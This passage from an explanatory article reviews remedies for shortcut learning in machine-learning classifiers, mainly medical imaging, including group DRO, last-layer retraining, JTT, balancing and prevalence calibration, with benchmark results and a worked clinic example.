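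Other systems may have even less published evidence. The commercial skin classifier reacted to surgical ink in an experiment, which did not measure how often ink has misled doctors in practice. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), a review, found only a handful of randomised trials of deployed prediction models and no clear reporting standards for studies of deployment. Many articles left out how the hospital chose its threshold or monitored the system. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new studies, noted that most of them did not reach silent testing or prospective trials.

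Branwen's claim that shortcuts rarely ruin systems in use therefore remains largely untested in medicine.

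## Trials of remedies

If the first clinic discovers that its case-file software is counting pages, it can change the data, the training procedure or the finished model. Researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy, mostly on benchmarks where they already knew the cue.

### Balancing the groups

The label and the cue together divide the clinic's 1,000 files into four groups. The table compares the page rule with a rule based on a symptom that agrees with the label in 80% of the files in each group.

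| Group | Files | Error of the page rule | Error of the symptom rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, long file | 170 | 0% | 20% |
| Urgent, short file | 30 | 100% | 20% |
| Routine, long file | 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Routine, short file | 720 | 0% | 20% |
| **Average over files** | | **11%** | **20%** |
| **Average over groups** | | **50%** | **20%** |
| **Worst group** | | **100%** | **20%** |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over files, so the model tends to learn the page rule. If the four groups count equally, the page rule is wrong half the time, and training no longer rewards it.

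One way to make the groups count equally is to weight the files, so that each urgent short file counts 8.3 times and each routine short file 0.35 times. This keeps all the data, but the 30 urgent short files now account for a quarter of the average loss, and a flexible model may memorise them. Another way is to discard files until every group has 30, which leaves only 120 of the 1,000. A milder version keeps 294 files by discarding just enough routine short files to make urgency equally common among long and short files.

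None of this works if a group is empty, as in the early COVID-19 collections, where the source predicted the label perfectly.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the worst group into the objective itself. They look for the parameters θ that minimise the largest average loss in any group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

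Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps a weight for each group of training examples. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model using the weighted losses. If η is 0.1 and two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.1 and 2.3, the group with the higher loss has about nine times the weight of the other after ten steps. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual, but every training example needs a group label.

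The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

At first, group DRO helped little on some tasks. A large network can fit every training example, exceptions included, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the new objective has little left to reduce. On the hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Group DRO worked well only when the researchers kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, by penalising large weights or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training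 with a similar penalty.

After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal group weights and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with equal weights and 93.5% with group DRO. In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the cue was negation. Equal weights lowered worst-group accuracy there from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently by overemphasising the rarest group, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

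### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining a whole network is unnecessary if it has already learned the intended features but gives them too little weight. To check for this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds test pictures with plain grey. A normally trained network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% on the original pictures and 94% on the grey ones. The networks could therefore recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

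One remedy is to train a network as usual, then discard its last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are the same size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the hair-colour task. Fitting the new layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the digit. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit always matched, the new layer recovered the vehicle much less accurately. A network can therefore fail to learn a feature properly, and reweighting the last layer cannot fix that.

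Useful information in a network's earlier layers can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Guessing the groups from a first model's errors

If nobody has recorded the cue, a first model's mistakes may help identify the examples where the cue fails. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, marks the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in training a second model. At the clinic, a first model that followed file length would get exactly the 30 urgent short files and the 80 routine long ones wrong. If each of these counted ten times, the page rule would be right for 890 of 1,990 weighted files, or 45%, and the symptom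 would still be right for 80%.

Whether the method works depends on why the first model fails. Its errors would also include files that the clinicians mislabelled, and training would then push the second model strongly towards reproducing the wrong labels.

The table shows Waterbirds results as Kirichenko and colleagues collected them.

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
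| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Discarding data to equalise the groups | Training and tuning | 89.1% | Not given |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | New last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Differences of two or three points between methods mean little here, since the two papers' figures for ordinary training differ by 11 points (63.7% and 74.9%). The results also date from 2022 or earlier and concern a single cue that the experimenters introduced.

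### Comparisons on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods on two tasks. In the first, networks detected fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the researchers selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the label in 95% of them. In the second, networks detected drusen (deposits under the retina), and the cue was an image filter that the researchers had added. The table shows AUCs on tests that reversed the link between cue and label.

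| Method | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing by repeating images from rare groups | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separating features (distance correlation) | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| The same, with balancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separating features (mutual information) | 0.85 | 0.97 |

In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to predict the cue from the network's embeddings, while the network is trained to make it fail. The separating methods split each embedding into one part for the disease and one for the cue, then penalise statistical dependence between the parts. Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of that dependence.

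For the X-rays, balancing produced almost all of the improvement. The best elaborate methods scored only 0.01 higher than balancing, much less than the variation between training runs. The elaborate methods helped more with the retinal images, where the balanced networks' results varied widely. All of these methods, including balancing, require the cue's value for every training image.

Balancing also left information about the cue in the embeddings. On the X-rays, a simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex with 67% accuracy from the part of the embedding meant for the disease. As in the knee study, this didn't mean that the diagnosis depended on that information.

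Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected a trained network's scores without changing the network itself. Their task was to detect collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the cue. Suppose 75% of the images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one. A network trained on these images effectively starts from odds of 3:1 for an image with a drain and 1:3 for an image without one. To treat the groups alike, we can divide the odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiply them by 3 for the others. A patient with a drain and a score of 60% then falls to 33%, while a patient without a drain and a score of 40% rises to 67%. Kina and Petersen applied the same principle by fitting a separate correction curve to each group.

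Before the correction, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on images that fit the link between drains and collapsed lungs in the training data (collapsed lungs with drains and healthy ones without) and 0.23 on images that contradicted it. After the correction, its AUC was 0.73 on both. Retraining the last layer did less well, with a combined score of 0.56 compared with 0.73 for the correction.

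This kind of correction is useful for developers who build on a foundation model they can't alter. But with one such model, MedSigLIP, it raised the AUC on the contradicting images from 0.57 to 0.87 and lowered the other AUC from 0.89 to 0.76, so it may have overcorrected. Each dataset had only 100 test images, so the exact figures are uncertain. The software also needs data on whether each patient has a drain, both in training and in daily use.

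### A clean subset as a teacher

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tried to avoid labelling the cue across the whole collection. They trained a "teacher" network on a cue-free fifth of the images. A "student" network then learned from the remaining images, with an added penalty whenever its predictions differed from the teacher's. They applied the penalty at several layers as well as at the output, because networks tended to pick up diffuse cues, such as noise, in early layers and local ones, such as a small square, in later layers.

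The researchers planted these cues in chest X-rays. They then measured the gap in sensitivity between patients whose images fit the planted link between cue and label and patients whose images contradicted it. A gap of 0 is ideal. The figures are for a link of 95%.

| Training | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CutMix (pasting patches between images) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
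| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| With a teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, on images without the cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The comparison is unfair to group DRO and JTT, because the researchers used recommended settings without tuning them for these data. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO depends on the right amount of regularisation. The poor results are still relevant to a developer who doesn't know the cue, because that developer would have no good way to tune these methods.

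The teacher did much better without cue labels for the student's images, but it still needed clean examples. The researchers could easily provide these because they could set them aside before planting the cue. In a real collection, someone would have to recognise the cue to select images without it, or find a source where it doesn't occur.

### Removing or masking the cue

Removing a cue from the training data doesn't teach a network to ignore it. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against plain grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on test pictures with grey backgrounds and 75.2% on those with land or water backgrounds. Training on pictures in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and water raised the latter figure to 91.9%. Developers who mask a cue in training therefore have to mask it in use too, or include training examples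 in which the cue is present but uninformative.

Masking also requires the cue to be confined to one place, and in chest X-rays it often isn't. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise which of four collections an X-ray came from, using only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from its centre. The networks were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could tell one pair of collections from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy.

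A less drastic approach is to keep the whole image but penalise attention to the wrong area. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a penalty when a network's heat map was brighter outside the lungs than inside them. A second penalty applied when blurring, shuffling and darkening the lungs had very different effects on the output. Together, the two penalties raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, from 0.899 to 0.931.

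This is weak evidence that the network relied less on shortcuts, because the training and test images came from the same collection, which combined several sources. A cue inside the lungs could have raised the score as easily as a sign of disease. The researchers also added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before splitting the data, so copies of one X-ray may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

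### Randomising how people collect data

Randomised collection, which Dietterich recommended after his insect project, can keep a cue out of the data, whereas balancing and masking deal with it once it is there. If people photograph specimens in random order, bubbles, lighting and anything else that changes from day to day have no systematic link to the label.

Random assignment still leaves some imbalance by chance. If a hospital used a coin toss to assign 200 ill and 200 healthy volunteers to two scanners, the percentages of ill and healthy volunteers assigned to a given scanner would usually differ by less than ten percentage points. In a larger study, the difference would be smaller.

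Randomisation can't repair existing records, and it is often impractical or unethical in ordinary care. A hospital can't send very ill patients to a distant scanner just to balance its data, or withhold a chest drain to get better images. Randomisation also can't remove cues that arise from the patient's condition or its treatment, whatever the order of the scans.

Developers can imitate randomisation by editing images. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image model on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which significantly improved its accuracy on new combinations of object and background. Editing takes little effort, but it randomises only the features that the editor thinks to change.

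### Why adding a hospital can make results worse

Developers often hope that data from more hospitals will cancel out each hospital's peculiarities. Compton and colleagues tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from two hospitals, then tested both at both hospitals. For each network, they measured accuracy at each hospital for patients with and without the disease, then compared the networks on the lowest of these four figures.

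Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

The proposed cause is that diseases are more common in some collections than others, so combining two collections creates a link between hospital and disease that neither collection had alone. Suppose 30% of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 1% at hospital B. A patient at B has signs that are 20 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. A network trained only at A starts from odds of 30:70, multiplies them by 20 and gives this patient a 90% probability of pneumonia. A network trained at both hospitals can recognise that the image came from B, so it starts from odds of 1:99 and reaches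 only 17%. It therefore misses the patient if the threshold is 50%.

If the rates stay the same, the lower figure is correct, since only 17% of such patients at B will have pneumonia, and a network that takes the hospital into account will be more accurate on average. But it will also miss more of the ill patients at B, and its estimates will be wrong if the disease becomes more common there.

Adding healthy patients could also make a network less likely to diagnose anyone, even if it didn't use the hospital as a cue. But in 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a rule based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others. A general drop in diagnoses doesn't explain this pattern well. Adding a hospital's data almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which was harder to recognise from the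 images.

Compton and colleagues then discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, as in the milder version of balancing at the clinic. Balancing improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt, but the balanced pair did better than a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

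In the pneumonia study, the network trained at two hospitals had the highest AUC at a third. Compton and colleagues' results don't contradict that finding, because they measured decisions at a fixed threshold instead of AUC. Adding the same data could improve one measure and worsen the other.

### Must developers know the cue in advance?

The main objection to these methods is that most of them need somebody to name the cue and record it for each example. The clinic could count pages once it suspected that file length was the cue, but it would have no reason to do so before then. Removing one known cue can also lead a model to rely on another, as the knee researchers found.

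Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO could maintain high worst-group accuracy even when they specified the groups imprecisely. A hospital could group patients by scanner or department, which it already records, and this might reduce the model's reliance on several unknown cues linked to them. But it offers little protection against a cue that varies within every department, such as whether a patient has a drain.

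Methods that infer the groups address the need for group labels more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues mention later work by Qiu and colleagues, who retrain the last layer on withheld examples and give more weight to those with a high loss, so they don't need a balanced set. In 2022, however, nearly all methods in this field still used group-labeled examples to choose their settings, even if they trained without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such examples should also train on them.

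The replies mostly reduce how much people have to know. JTT needs cue labels only for tuning, and the teacher needs only a clean subset. Randomised collection reduces it the most, because people have to know which steps of the collection to randomise but not which cues those steps would otherwise create. Without any of these, a developer can still apply a remedy but cannot reliably tell whether it worked until the link between cue and label changes.

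### When the cue carries real information

Kina and Petersen point out that forcing a network to ignore a cue can also discard useful information related to it. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a small example of this when they retrained a model to rely less on backgrounds. The model lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background helps to identify the object.

The clinic faces the same choice. Suppose its staff can review only 250 of the 1,000 patients and choose them by file length, by the symptom, or by the symptom with long files first. At the second clinic, file length is unrelated to urgency. The table shows how many of the 200 urgent patients they would find with each method.

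| Order of review | First clinic | First-time visitors among them, of 30 | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long files | 170 | 0 | 50 |
| Patients with the symptom | 125 | 19 | 125 |
| Patients with the symptom, long files first | 150 | 14 | 125 |

At the first clinic, staff who ignored length would find 45 fewer urgent patients, but they would find 19 of the first-time visitors whom the page rule always misses. Using length only to order the patients who have the symptom would recover some of the loss, without reducing the number found at the second clinic. It would find fewer urgent patients than ignoring length where long files belong mainly to stable patients. In the earlier example of such a clinic, where 20% of urgent patients and 60% of the rest have long files, staff would find about 113 urgent patients this way, compared with 125 if they ignored length.
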